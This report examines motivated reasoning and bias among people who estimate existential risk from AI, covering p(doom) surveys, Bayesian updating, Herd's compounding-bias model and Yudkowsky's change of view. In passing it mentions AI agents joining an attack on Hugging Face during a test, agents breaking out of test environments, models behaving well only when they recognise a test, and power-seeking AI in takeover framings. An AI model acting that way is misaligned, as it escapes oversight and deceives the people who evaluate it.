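# Motivated reasoning and psychological drivers among people working on existential risk from AI

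## What motivated reasoning is, and why AI risk leaves room for it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. People who work on it must judge questions on which there is little direct evidence, and many of them have careers, friendships and hopes for their own lives that depend on the answers. This can lead to what psychologists call motivated reasoning, which is reasoning unconsciously biased towards a conclusion that a person wants for reasons other than its truth. It can affect people who expect catastrophe as well as those who expect safety.

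Existential risk from AI covers more than one outcome. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes extinction, in which no human remains alive, from the collapse of civilisation, which some people could survive. Surveys often add "disempowerment", in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future.

### Who works on the risk, and what they expect

Many of the researchers work at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have staff working on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. Others work at universities or at nonprofits such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), or campaign for governments to slow or stop development. Much of the money and many of the recruits come through effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence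 and reasoning to try to do the most good. Much of the early writing appeared on the forum LessWrong, the centre of a network known as the rationalist community. People move between these organisations. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning that the labs were gambling with humanity's future, had also worked at OpenAI, as had Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a prominent sceptic of extinction forecasts.

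P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI leads to existential catastrophe. L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité* (2026) traces the term to a Boston programmer in 2009 and credits the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising it. Estimates range from effectively zero, from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, to 99%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, according to Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given 10–25%, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gave 20% in 2023, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

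Coxon's resignation prompted more estimates. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects two higher estimates: about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Irving gave no date, and Williams assumed no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. Amodei was speaking of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" on the scale of civilisation, which need not mean extinction. These people may therefore disagree less than a ranking of their numbers would suggest.

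The broadest recent survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016. It ran its latest round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the group sent 19,874 invitations, got a 10% response rate, and included 1,580 respondents in its analysis. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 10%, and the mean was 18%. The median was 5% in the October 2023 round, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers in the newer round answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more, with some at 100%. The sample probably underrepresents people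 from frontier labs, which publish less and less in the venues from which AI Impacts drew its addresses.

Other exercises give lower or higher numbers, but they estimate the chance of different events, not p(doom). *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project in which AI systems forecast a chance below 0.5% that AI will kill roughly a billion people by 2030, and below 5% by 2050. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing "catastrophic harm" within five years, defined as at least a million deaths or a loss of at least $100 billion.

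### Wanting the truth and wanting an answer

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda divides the motives that affect thinking into two kinds. A person with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, while a person with a directional goal wants a particular answer. Most later research on motivated reasoning rests on this distinction.

Accuracy goals generally improve reasoning. In the experiments that Kunda reviewed, people who expected to justify their judgments to others relied less on first impressions and considered more alternatives, but only if they were warned before they saw the evidence. More effort doesn't always help, though. In one experiment, irrelevant details made people's predictions less extreme, and this effect was stronger among those who expected to justify themselves because they were trying harder to use all the information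 they had.

A directional goal influences what people remember. Someone who wants to believe they will succeed academically recalls past successes more readily than failures, then builds a theory of why their character suits them to study. In Kunda's account, this person does not feel biased, because they are trying to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer and do not notice that they would have recalled different facts if they had wanted a different conclusion. Kunda borrowed the phrase "illusion of objectivity" for this.

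However, people come to believe what they want only as far as they can justify it, and strong enough evidence often forces them to accept an unwelcome conclusion. In laboratory studies, the measured effect of motivation on belief is usually modest. But how much the need for justification constrains people depends on the evidence available, and there are respectable arguments for almost any estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe. Someone who wants the risk to be low can truthfully cite a long record of failed predictions of doom, while someone with a stake in its being high can truthfully cite agents that have already broken out of their test environments.

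Psychologists use the term "need for closure" for the desire to have any definite answer, even a bad one, rather than remain uncertain. Time pressure can trigger this need, so a researcher who must choose a project this month may settle on a view of AI risk just to have one.

### Four things it is easily mistaken for

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, weigh and remember evidence in ways that favour what one already believes, whether or not one wants it to be true. A researcher who has expected catastrophe for ten years, and would be delighted to be wrong, may still find reports of misbehaving models more convincing than reports of well-behaved ones.

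Motivated reasoning, unlike lying, affects what a person believes. An executive who privately puts the risk at 20% but tells a legislator it is 1% is lying, though they may have reasoned well to reach the 20% estimate. If motivated reasoning had led the executive to say 1%, they would believe that figure.

Wishful thinking, in the plain sense, means believing what you want to believe without building a case for it. An engineer who says that things will work out because they always have, and never reads a paper on alignment, is thinking wishfully. A motivated reasoner in Kunda's sense would read the papers and come away with a detailed argument that today's training methods will still work in far stronger systems.

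A selection effect is a pattern in a group's beliefs that comes from who joins or stays, without anyone changing their mind. Before a public event at Harvard on existential risk from AI, the audience's median estimate of that risk was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among AI researchers polled in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to self-selection and partly to changes in the question and the two years between the surveys. People who chose to attend were probably already worried about extinction. The same caution applies to a series of interviews in which several current and former lab employees speak openly of extinction, because the nonprofit Palisade Research found its interviewees through its own contacts and concedes that they are not representative, as SMARTmania reported in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje,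 tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

It can be hard to tell whether studying the arguments about AI risk makes people worry or whether people who already worry choose to study them. Both explanations fit a correlation in Field's survey of 111 AI experts, in which the least concerned were also the least familiar with ideas such as instrumental convergence. This is the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, including self-preservation.

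### How evidence should move a belief

To see where a wish can enter, it helps to have the arithmetic of an unbiased change of mind. Odds compare the probability that a hypothesis is true with the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The Bayes factor is the number by which a piece of evidence multiplies those odds. It equals the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false:

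new odds = old odds × Bayes factor

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. A reader with a p(doom) of 10% might judge such an event three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. Their odds of doom would then rise from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%. A reader who started at 1% and applied the same factor would end at about 3%. They would still disagree widely despite treating the news the same way, so disagreement alone is not a sign that either is biased.

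A third reader also began at 10% but badly wants the risk to be small. This reader dwells on the artificial setting of the test and settles on a factor of 1.5, which raises the probability only to about 14%. Nobody can look up the correct factor, and an unbiased person might have chosen 1.5 too. If four such independent events occurred, a factor of 3 each time would take a reader from 10% to 90%, while a factor of 1.5 would take them to 36%.

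Forecasters have split in this way over a single event. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model, those who expected early government restrictions on powerful models saw this as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected late restrictions argued that voluntary restraint replaces state action, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The first group treated the news as evidence for early restrictions (a Bayes factor above 1), while the second treated it as weak evidence or as evidence against them.

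Some apparent evidence should not change anyone's estimate of the risk. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models answered the question that AI Impacts had asked researchers. If the models got their 10% figure from published polls, they would have given it whether the true risk was large or tiny, so their agreement would have a Bayes factor of about 1.

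### Why intuition is a poor guide here

Since nobody can look up the Bayes factors, people rely on judgment, and they need to know when an expert's judgment deserves trust. Gary Klein had spent his career documenting the good intuitions of fire commanders and other professionals, while Daniel Kahneman had documented how intuition misleads nearly everyone. Their joint article is an early example of adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find what evidence would move each side. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) agreed that skilled intuition requires an environment with stable regularities, long practice in it, and quick, clear feedback. Nurses in intensive care for newborns meet all three conditions, and some can sense a dangerous infection before the blood test turns positive. Long-range political forecasters do not meet all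 three, and in one well-known study the experts forecast no better than untrained newspaper readers.

Forecasts of AI catastrophe do badly on each count.

Forecasters of advanced AI lack stable regularities to learn from, because no one has observed a system that exceeds human ability across the board. They must decide which familiar thing such a system will resemble. Field found that experts cluster around two pictures, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. An estimate depends heavily on which picture the forecaster chooses, and past cases can't settle that choice. Answers also change with how the question is framed. In the December 2024 survey, researchers gave 2042 as the median date by which machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when asked about automating every occupation.

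Many people in the field have spent years training models or studying how they fail, which is related to forecasting whether AI will cause a catastrophe but is a different task. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for being skilled at some tasks in a field but not others. For example, a financial analyst may judge well whether a firm will prosper but have no skill at judging whether its shares are cheap. The analyst does not notice where their skill ends, and a machine learning researcher asked for a p(doom) may not notice either.

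**Quick and clear feedback.** If a forecast of extinction from AI came true, no one would be left to learn from it. Survival would be weak evidence against the forecast, because a forecaster who gave extinction a 10% chance also gave survival a 90% chance. Khlaaf makes a version of this point in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, objecting that scientific claims must be open to disproof. Feedback can also mislead. If a future model behaved well only when it recognised a test, each passed test would make its developers more confident without telling them how the model behaves outside tests.

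In Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that such figures come from no validated model or method and lend false precision to vague fears. Their criticism of the numbers is persuasive, and some of the people who give numbers would accept it. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" and that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate. But a p(doom) of nearly zero is also a forecast with no validated method behind it, so the criticism doesn't justify dismissing only the high estimates. Confidence doesn't help to choose between high and low estimates either, since Kahneman and Klein found it an unreliable sign of accuracy.

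Narrower questions about AI can be tested. An experimenter can learn within days whether a training method reduces a particular kind of misbehaviour in a current model. Forecasters can predict when a capability will arrive and wait to see if they were right; the survey median for when machines will outdo people at every task moved from 2059 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The forecasting project that Harford describes also includes questions about losses of a billion pounds or a thousand lives, and people would be alive to check those forecasts. People dispute how far skill at these questions carries over to predicting extinction, because the most serious arguments concern systems unlike any yet built. Still, a good record on the narrower questions is evidence of forecasting skill, which a p(doom) estimate alone cannot provide.

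### A motive does not refute a belief

Weak evidence, high stakes and missing feedback make motivated reasoning likely somewhere in this field, but they do not show who is wrong. A motive for a belief does not show that the belief is false, and this rule applies throughout the report. Suppose safety researchers say the risk exceeds 10% and lab employees say it does not. Critics say the researchers want the risk to be high because it makes their work important, and the researchers answer that lab employees want it to be low because their pay depends on it. Both accusations could be accurate. If motives refuted beliefs, both groups would be wrong about the risk, which is impossible because it either exceeds 10% or does not.

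A debunking argument makes the more careful claim that a belief is unreliable because of what caused it. Such an argument can succeed, but it has to show that the motive shaped the judgment, and even then it only removes a reason to trust the person's word. In an interview with Palisade, Mary Phuong, a researcher at Google DeepMind, invited viewers to be suspicious because a lab pays her salary. That is a reason to check her claims about AI against the behaviour of AI systems, where her salary has no bearing on the result.

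## How a wish bends a conclusion, step by step

Suppose an engineer at a frontier lab likes her work and wants existential risk from AI to be small. Over a few years she comes to believe that it is, without ever deciding to believe it or accepting an argument she can see is bad. Her wish may still have affected her conclusion, because she had to choose how to frame the question, what to read, how hard to test each argument, what to keep in mind and when to stop. A campaigner who gave up a career to warn people about AI faces the same choices, perhaps with the opposite wish, since a small risk would mean the sacrifice was for nothing.

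### A comfortable thought as a reward

Seth Herd studied the brain basis of cognitive bias for a US intelligence research programme before moving to alignment in 2022. In *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* (2026), he proposes that the brain steers thinking the way it steers other behaviour, through reinforcement learning, in which people and animals repeat what has led to reward and avoid what has led to something unpleasant. People usually find it rewarding to get the right answer, but also to get an answer that they or their friends like, and the brain mixes the two kinds of reward when it predicts how a line of thought will turn out.

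Suppose the engineer starts reading a paper that argues today's safety training will fail in stronger models. Before assessing the argument, she faintly senses where it leads. If it is right, she will have to admit a mistake, rethink many connected beliefs and perhaps leave her job. That prospect is slightly unpleasant, and her attention moves elsewhere. Because this happens before she has consciously faced the conclusion, she doesn't notice herself avoiding it. Herd's own example is that fear of writing the article badly, and so putting readers off an important subject, had been getting in the way of writing it at all.

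The wish may be for good news, or it may come from attachment to a theory, to a group, or to an image of oneself as clear-sighted about doom.

Neuroscientists have good evidence that the brain learns from reward, but extending this to beliefs about AI is an inference. Herd concedes that researchers have not agreed on how the brain carries out complex thought. Confirmation bias can also arise because people start from different prior beliefs, distrust different sources, and prefer ideas that fit what they already think. Most of the experiments below don't separate these causes from motive, but a few that do suggest that motive accounts for part of the bias.

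### Choosing a framing

Anyone estimating AI risk has to decide how to break the question into parts before weighing the evidence. Herd contrasts two well-known approaches from 2022. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out six steps that must all occur for disaster: people develop advanced AI, they give it dangerous levels of power, its goals are misaligned, nobody corrects this, it seeks power, and the result is an existential catastrophe. He gave each step a probability and multiplied them to get about 5%, which he later raised to 10%. Nate Soares of MIRI instead listed conditions that must all hold for success if AI that matches human abilities arrives soon. The state of the world must allow people to use AI well, someone must solve the technical problem of alignment, and the organisations in charge must work well enough to deploy the AI for good ends. Soares thought each condition unlikely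 and put the risk above 90%.

The layout's effect is easiest to see in a reader who has no strong views and gives every item on a list the same probability.

| Probability given to every item | Risk, if six steps must all occur for disaster | Risk, if three conditions must all hold for success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% | 87.5% |
| 60% | 4.7% | 78% |
| 70% | 12% | 66% |
| 90% | 53% | 27% |

If every probability is set at 50%, the first layout multiplies six of them together and gives a risk of 1.6%. The second gives a 12.5% chance of success, and so a risk of 87.5%. The same uncertainty therefore produces very different estimates of risk, depending on the layout.

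The layout would make no difference to someone who reasoned perfectly. A reader would have to give each item about 98% to express either a 5% risk on the list of three conditions or a 90% risk on the list of six steps. People are rarely comfortable writing 98% six times in a row about events that have never happened, so they drift towards the middle of the scale. Multiplying those middling numbers produces a high risk on the first list and a low risk on the second.

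Both layouts also make it easy to forget that the probability of each item should assume the earlier items have already happened. For instance, if people have built a misaligned AI and given it great power, it is more likely to seek still more power. Likewise, a world capable enough to solve alignment probably has better-run organisations. A reader who forgets this makes the final product too small, and so underestimates the risk in the first layout and overestimates it in the second.

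The two published figures also differ for other reasons. Carlsmith's includes the chance that advanced AI never arrives, while Soares's assumes that it arrives soon. The gap also doesn't show that either author chose a framing because of a wish. Herd thinks neither author is tied to one framing, and managed to get the same estimate from both framings, but only by deliberately aiming for agreement. The engineer has no reason to make that effort. If she sees the list of six steps first and likes the result, she may never try the other framing.

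Herd looked for experiments measuring how framing affects beliefs this complex and found none close enough to use. Framing has the least evidence of the effects discussed here, though it may be the largest.

### Selecting evidence

For decades, psychologists have studied how people choose what to read. In a typical experiment, they ask people for their view on an issue, offer them a list of articles, half of which agree with that view, and count which ones they pick. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) pooled 91 such studies with just under 8,000 participants. People preferred material that agreed with them, with an odds ratio of about 1.92, or nearly two agreeing articles for each disagreeing one. Dolores Albarracín described this more positively to the Illinois News Bureau, noting that people are willing to seek out the other side close to one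 time in three.

Hart and colleagues express the strength of the preference as *d*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. It was 0.36 overall, which is moderate by the standards of psychology. It rose to 0.51 on issues tied to people's lasting values, such as abortion, and fell to 0.24 on others. AI risk probably belongs with the first kind for anyone who has built a life around it. The preference was also stronger among people with little confidence in their view (0.45) than among the confident (0.23), perhaps because the unsure have more to fear from a good counterargument. The researchers had expected people to choose more evenly when the issue would affect their own future, but they did not find this.

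However, the preference reversed, to −0.39, when opposing material was more useful for a task, such as preparing for a debate. That is encouraging for a field whose members often argue in public, although people who read an opponent's essay to rebut it are not trying to find out whether the opponent is right.

People may favour arguments from their own side even when told to be fair. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, ran two experiments on gun control and affirmative action, with 126 and 136 politics students at Stony Brook University. They told the students to view the information even-handedly so that they could explain the issue to others. Each student then saw a grid of 16 hidden arguments, labelled by source, and could open eight. The most knowledgeable third opened arguments from their own side 70–75% of the time. Knowledgeable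 opponents of gun control, for example, opened on average six arguments from the National Rifle Association or the Republican Party and two from the other side.

These experiments show that people prefer information that matches what they already believe, which is not always what they wish were true. *When freedom of choice leads to bias* partly separates the two. In that study, people who learned of a threat to their health preferred reassuring information, possibly even when it conflicted with their own opinion, though the researchers call this tentative. If the same holds for AI, someone who expects catastrophe might still be drawn to articles that offer a way out.

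It's unclear how far this applies to specialists. Most of the groups Hart and colleagues analysed were university students choosing from a short list. Someone who has worked on alignment for five years already knows the main arguments on each side. For such people, as Herd suggests, selection mostly means choosing which arguments to take seriously and think about at length, and no experiment has measured that.

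### Judging the evidence

The engineer now has two papers. One reports that a safety method still works as models grow, and the other that it stops working. She reads the first and agrees with it. With the second, she checks the sample size, wonders whether the test was too artificial, and remembers a similar result that later proved wrong. All three objections may be fair. Her bias is that she didn't look for objections to the first paper, where she would have found equally fair ones.

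Taber and Lodge observed a very similar effect. After the grid task, each student switched to the other political issue and rated the strength of eight arguments, four on each side, from 0 to 100. Taber and Lodge told them to set their feelings aside. Students who knew the most about politics, and those who felt most strongly about the issue, generally rated arguments for their own side as stronger. The least knowledgeable and the least committed showed little or no such difference.

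A computer secretly timed the students as they read. Those with the most knowledge or the strongest views spent 25–50% longer on arguments they disagreed with. To find out what students did with the extra time, Taber and Lodge asked those in the second experiment to write down their thoughts about four of the arguments. They wrote down far more thoughts about the arguments they disagreed with, and almost all of those thoughts were attacks.

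After reading and rating a balanced set of arguments, the most knowledgeable third of the students held more extreme attitudes than before. On affirmative action, the increase averaged 27%. Students who had rated the arguments even-handedly showed no significant shift, which supports the idea that biased judging caused the shift in the others.

Herd reports that several studies that found expertise worsens bias have since failed to replicate, although expertise doesn't usually reduce bias either. A related "backfire effect", in which contrary evidence strengthens a belief, has turned out to be rare. Herd estimates from research on political bias that people typically rate evidence they agree with 8–16% higher than evidence of the same quality that they disagree with. On a seven-point scale, that is roughly the difference between 3.5 and 4.

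Taber and Lodge themselves offer a respectable defence of the students. Someone who has thought carefully about an issue has reason to trust that thinking over a new argument from a political opponent, and one could replace "bias" with "scepticism" throughout their paper. A researcher who has already examined twenty claims that AI is about to kill everyone can reasonably spend less time on the twenty-first. The defence fails when people distort all new evidence to fit their views, because then no evidence could change their minds.

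### Remembering it and deciding to stop

Memory adds a smaller and less certain bias. Hart and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis that found people remember agreeable information better (*d* = 0.23), though flaws in the older studies had inflated that figure. Herd found effects ranging from about 10% to none, and in some studies people remembered opposing arguments better. These experiments mostly prompt people to recall a list they saw earlier. They do not measure which arguments come to mind unprompted, which probably matters more for a belief that forms over years.

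The opposing arguments people remember may not be the good ones. Three months later, the engineer may have forgotten the careful paper but still recall an absurd post predicting doom by Christmas. When she rehearses the case against her view, she rebuts the post rather than the paper. If the argument that annoyed her most were also the best one, though, remembering it would help her test her view.

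Eventually she has to decide that she has thought about the matter enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls it "motivated stopping" when a person stops searching because they like the current answer, and "motivated continuation" when they keep searching because they don't. Unlike biased judging, both can happen without her misjudging any single argument.

Suppose there are five equally strong arguments, each as likely to favour low risk as high risk. A reader who always finishes all five will find the comfortable side ahead half the time. A reader who stops as soon as the comfortable side is ahead will end on that side 69% of the time, because the chance of stopping is 1/2 after one argument, 1/8 after three and 1/16 after five.

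In the remaining 31% of cases, the uncomfortable side finishes ahead by an average of 2.2 arguments. A reader who kept an exact score would therefore make no error on average, because the many small leads for one side would balance the few large leads for the other. But people rarely keep score, and Herd notes that they remember a conclusion more clearly than the reasoning behind it. "The risk is low" is much easier to remember than "one argument ahead after a short search".

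### Multiplying the stages

Each of these effects is modest, but Herd argues that their combined effect is not, because the output of one stage is the input of the next. To estimate the total, Herd expresses the bias at each stage as a Bayes factor in favour of the preferred belief. Each stage has a pair of factors in the table, the first for a person's own bias and the second for the biases of the people they trust. The last row is a recalculation.

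| | Very careful debiaser | Careful about selecting evidence | Typical thinker | Motivated, in an echo chamber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a framing | 1.05, 1.05 | 1.25, 1.25 | 1.25, 1.25 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Selecting evidence | 1.1, 1.1 | 1.1, 1.1 | 1.9, 2 | 2.5, 4 |
| Judging evidence | 1.06, 1.06 | 1.12, 1.12 | 1.12, 1.12 | 1.4, 1.4 |
| Remembering evidence | 1.02, 1.02 | 1.1, 1.1 | 1.1, 1.1 | 1.2, 1.2 |
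| All eight multiplied | 1.55 | 2.86 | 9.01 | 63.50 |
| After adjustment for correlation | 1.39 | 2.30 | 6.60 | 44.70 |
| A belief that deserves 50% becomes | 58% | 69% | 86% | 97% |
| The same, adjusting the logarithm | 58% | 68% | 82% | 95% |

For the typical thinker, the eight factors multiply to 9.01. Herd reduces this to 6.60 because the biases do not all push in the same direction, which turns odds of 1 to 1 into 6.6 to 1, or about 86%. Herd intends the second column as a caricature of an average scientist, who looks at all the evidence but is attached to a favourite framing. The first column describes a standard that Herd aspires to but does not claim to meet.

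The model applies equally to optimists and pessimists. If the evidence justified a p(doom) of 10%, a typical thinker attached to the idea of doom would end up at about 42%, and one attached to the idea of safety would end up below 2%. That gap would be enough to explain much of the disagreement in the field.

Most of the inputs are guesses, as Herd says repeatedly. The framing factors are not based on measurements, and the social factors rest on the assumption that other people's biases add about as much as one's own. Only three of the eight figures in the typical thinker's column have some experimental basis: 1.9 for selecting evidence, 1.12 for judging it and 1.1 for remembering it.

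The 1.9 comes from the odds ratio that Hart and colleagues found, which describes how many articles of each kind people choose. The model requires a Bayes factor, which describes how far the reading moves their beliefs. The same ratio of articles can move beliefs by different amounts. Suppose someone reads 19 articles that agree with them and 10 that do not. If each article is weak evidence, with a Bayes factor of 1.05 for its own side, the surplus of nine articles multiplies the odds by 1.05⁹, or about 1.6. If each article has a factor of 1.2, the surplus multiplies the odds by about 5.2. If the articles all repeat one argument that the reader already knew, they should not move the odds at all.

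The second and third columns differ only in the factors for selecting evidence, so the whole rise from 69% to 86% depends on treating a ratio of articles as a Bayes factor. The factor for judging evidence has a similar problem, because a 12% higher rating for an argument's quality does not necessarily raise a person's odds by 12%.

The correlation adjustment is also questionable. Herd describes it as multiplying the total by 0.7, but the table uses a different formula, which shrinks only the part of the factor above 1: 1 + 0.7 × (9.01 − 1) = 6.6. Neither formula suits factors that are multiplied together. Because their logarithms add, a discount for biases that partly cancel should apply to the logarithm, which means raising the total to the power of 0.7. That exponent is right if, for instance, 85% of the total push is towards the preferred belief and 15% is against it. The typical thinker's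 factor then falls to 9.01^0.7, or about 4.7, and the final belief to 82%. Correcting the error changes the results by only a few percentage points, and the choice of inputs matters far more. With only the personal factors for judging and remembering, taken at face value and without any adjustment, a belief that deserves 50% becomes 55%.

Herd offers a rough check from American politics, where surveys have found a gap of 57 percentage points between Republicans and Democrats on whether the 2020 election was stolen, and gaps of about 40 points on whether humans are causing global warming. These gaps show that groups can disagree widely on questions of fact, but not that compounding bias is the cause. People also choose parties that already share their views, and the two groups hear different evidence from sources they have different reasons to trust.

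Herd stands by only the claim that the biases compound, which is plausible because several small biases in the same direction add up to a larger one. But the method can turn an even chance into anything from 55% to 86% for an ordinary thinker, depending on which guesses one accepts, so the engineer cannot use it to work out how far to correct her own estimate.

### When people borrow each other's opinions

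The table leaves out one social effect that Herd suspects is large. Treating an expert's opinion as evidence is often sensible, since the expert may know something you don't, but it becomes a problem when several people do this and then listen to each other.

Suppose Ana has seen evidence with a Bayes factor of 3 in favour of catastrophe. Ben has seen no evidence himself but trusts Ana and adopts her view. Carla starts with a p(doom) of 10% and hears from both. If she knew where Ben's opinion came from, she would multiply her odds by 3 and arrive at 25%. If she treats the two opinions as independent, she multiplies her odds by 9 and arrives at 50%. Carla can make this mistake without wanting any particular answer, but a wish can make it more likely, because she is less likely to ask where Ben got his opinion if she likes it. The same double counting happens among people who reassure each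 other that the risk is low.

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested what happens when people see each other's estimates. The "wisdom of crowds" is the tendency for the average of many guesses to be closer to the truth than most individual guesses, because errors in opposite directions cancel. The researchers put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. Each student answered each question five times and was paid for every answer close to the truth. Between rounds, students saw the group's average for some questions, everyone's answers for others, and nothing for the rest.

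When students could see other people's estimates, their own converged. The groups' collective error hardly changed, but the students became more confident. The true answer also tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's range. Anyone who consulted a group after five rounds would have found 12 people in close agreement and might have taken this as a sign of accuracy.

Herd wrongly cites this experiment as showing that average and individual estimates got worse. The collective error fell slightly. Lorenz and colleagues use an identity in which the average individual error equals the collective error plus the diversity of the group. Since diversity also fell, the average individual error must have fallen too. Listening to others therefore helped the students on average, but it misled anyone who counted their agreement as 12 separate opinions.

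A later paper on the same question, *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (2022), describes the findings as conflicting, with some studies showing clear benefits for both groups and individuals. Forecasting extinction is also very different from estimating a number of murders. The Zurich students had no reason to care what the answer was, and the researchers could look it up. People who estimate p(doom) often know, like and employ one another. As a whole they have not converged, but the experiment is a reason to be wary of agreement within any one circle of them.

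Even a reader who avoids all of these errors can only weigh the arguments that people have produced. The forecaster Nuño Sempere has said that people have put more effort into producing arguments for existential risk from AI than against it. If so, a selection effect means that a newcomer who reads everything and judges it fairly will still find more arguments for risk, whatever the true level of risk is.

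One reply is that clever people kept working on the case for risk because it stood up to examination. That may be true, but people also keep working on a case because they have joined a community that values it. The imbalance in effort is probably smaller than it was, now that critics such as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have developed a sustained case on the other side and frontier labs have plenty of money they could spend on reassurance.

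Sempere's point affects what a reader should infer from the number of arguments for risk, though it doesn't make any particular argument a bad one. If a determined search would have found a dozen plausible arguments for catastrophe even if AI were safe, then the existence of a dozen is almost no evidence of danger (a Bayes factor close to 1), and only their quality can justify a change of mind.

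## Personal history and temperament

A person's life can affect what they believe about AI risk in two ways. Experience can change how much weight they give an argument. For example, someone who grew up hearing false predictions of famine may be slow to believe a prediction of extinction. Experience and temperament can also affect who chooses to study AI risk, which could fill the field with anxious people or with unusually calm ones. The best evidence on how experience changes judgment comes from people's own accounts of their lives, while personality surveys are more useful for studying who joins the field.

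### From wanting superintelligence to fearing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky is now among the best-known people who expect AI to kill everyone, but at first he wanted to build a superintelligence as fast as possible. In *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), one of a series of blog posts telling this story, he recalls reading a book at the age of nine in which the science fiction writer Jerry Pournelle answered the warnings of mass famine common in the 1960s and 1970s. He came away with a clear picture of two sides, the scientists and engineers who had raised living standards for centuries and the people who had opposed smallpox vaccination, anaesthetics in childbirth and steam engines. When somebody remarked that technology has risks as well as benefits, he assumed they wanted either applause or a way to regulate it out of existence.

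In *My Childhood Death Spiral* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky traces his high opinion of intelligence to his childhood. When he questioned his parents' Judaism, he was told that logic has limits and that he would understand when he had more experience. He decided that people who played down intelligence did not understand it. In 1996 he learned of the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines smarter than people build still smarter ones, and resolved to spend his life creating it. Someone then asked how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, since intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person. He dismissed this as denial. In a comment under the post, he adds that he had come to associate the point with poor analogies because critics so often used them to make it.

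The young Yudkowsky had learned that adults sometimes end an argument with a clever child by saying that intelligence isn't everything. That is evidence about why people say it, but not about whether a machine much smarter than humans would care about them.

By 1997 he had a more elaborate argument, which he takes apart in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008). Let *p* be the probability that life has meaning. If life has no meaning, every outcome is equally good, so nothing is gained or lost by building a superintelligence:

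expected gain from building = *p* × (gain if life has meaning) + (1 − *p*) × 0

The argument is that only the case in which life has meaning can affect the decision whether to build a superintelligence. Humans have failed for thousands of years to work out what that meaning is, but a superintelligence could find out and act on it, so people should build one. This reasoning seems to rule out the possibility that building it is a mistake.

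Yudkowsky's argument for building superintelligence assumed, without saying so, that any mind that worked out what was right would feel bound to do it. This leaves out the possibility that human life matters and the superintelligence doesn't care. If that possibility has a 20% chance and would bring a loss ten times the hoped-for gain, the expected loss is twice the gain. The other 80% can contribute at most 0.8 of the gain, so building is a bad bet. Yudkowsky writes that he was skilled enough at refutation to have found the gap. But he asked whether he was *allowed* to believe the views he liked, and whether he was *forced* to believe the ones he disliked.

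Yudkowsky's first doubts came in 1997 or 1998, during a debate about machines that could build things atom by atom. Other enthusiasts claimed that it would be easy to defend against such machines if they were used as weapons. He enjoyed finding flaws in arguments and thought this one was foolish. While attacking it, he noticed for the first time that humanity might not survive. He told himself that he had missed this earlier because he must have been too attached to the benefits and had flinched from the thought of extinction. But he kept his old plan to develop AI quickly, now reasoning that people needed AI before the dangerous machines arrived.

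He gave up the plan only in late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 designs for AI and saw what they would have done. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he compares the moment to a dam breaking, with years of unspoken doubts coming through at once. For about four years before that, he had known which wish had distorted his view, but he had kept the conclusions he reached under its influence.

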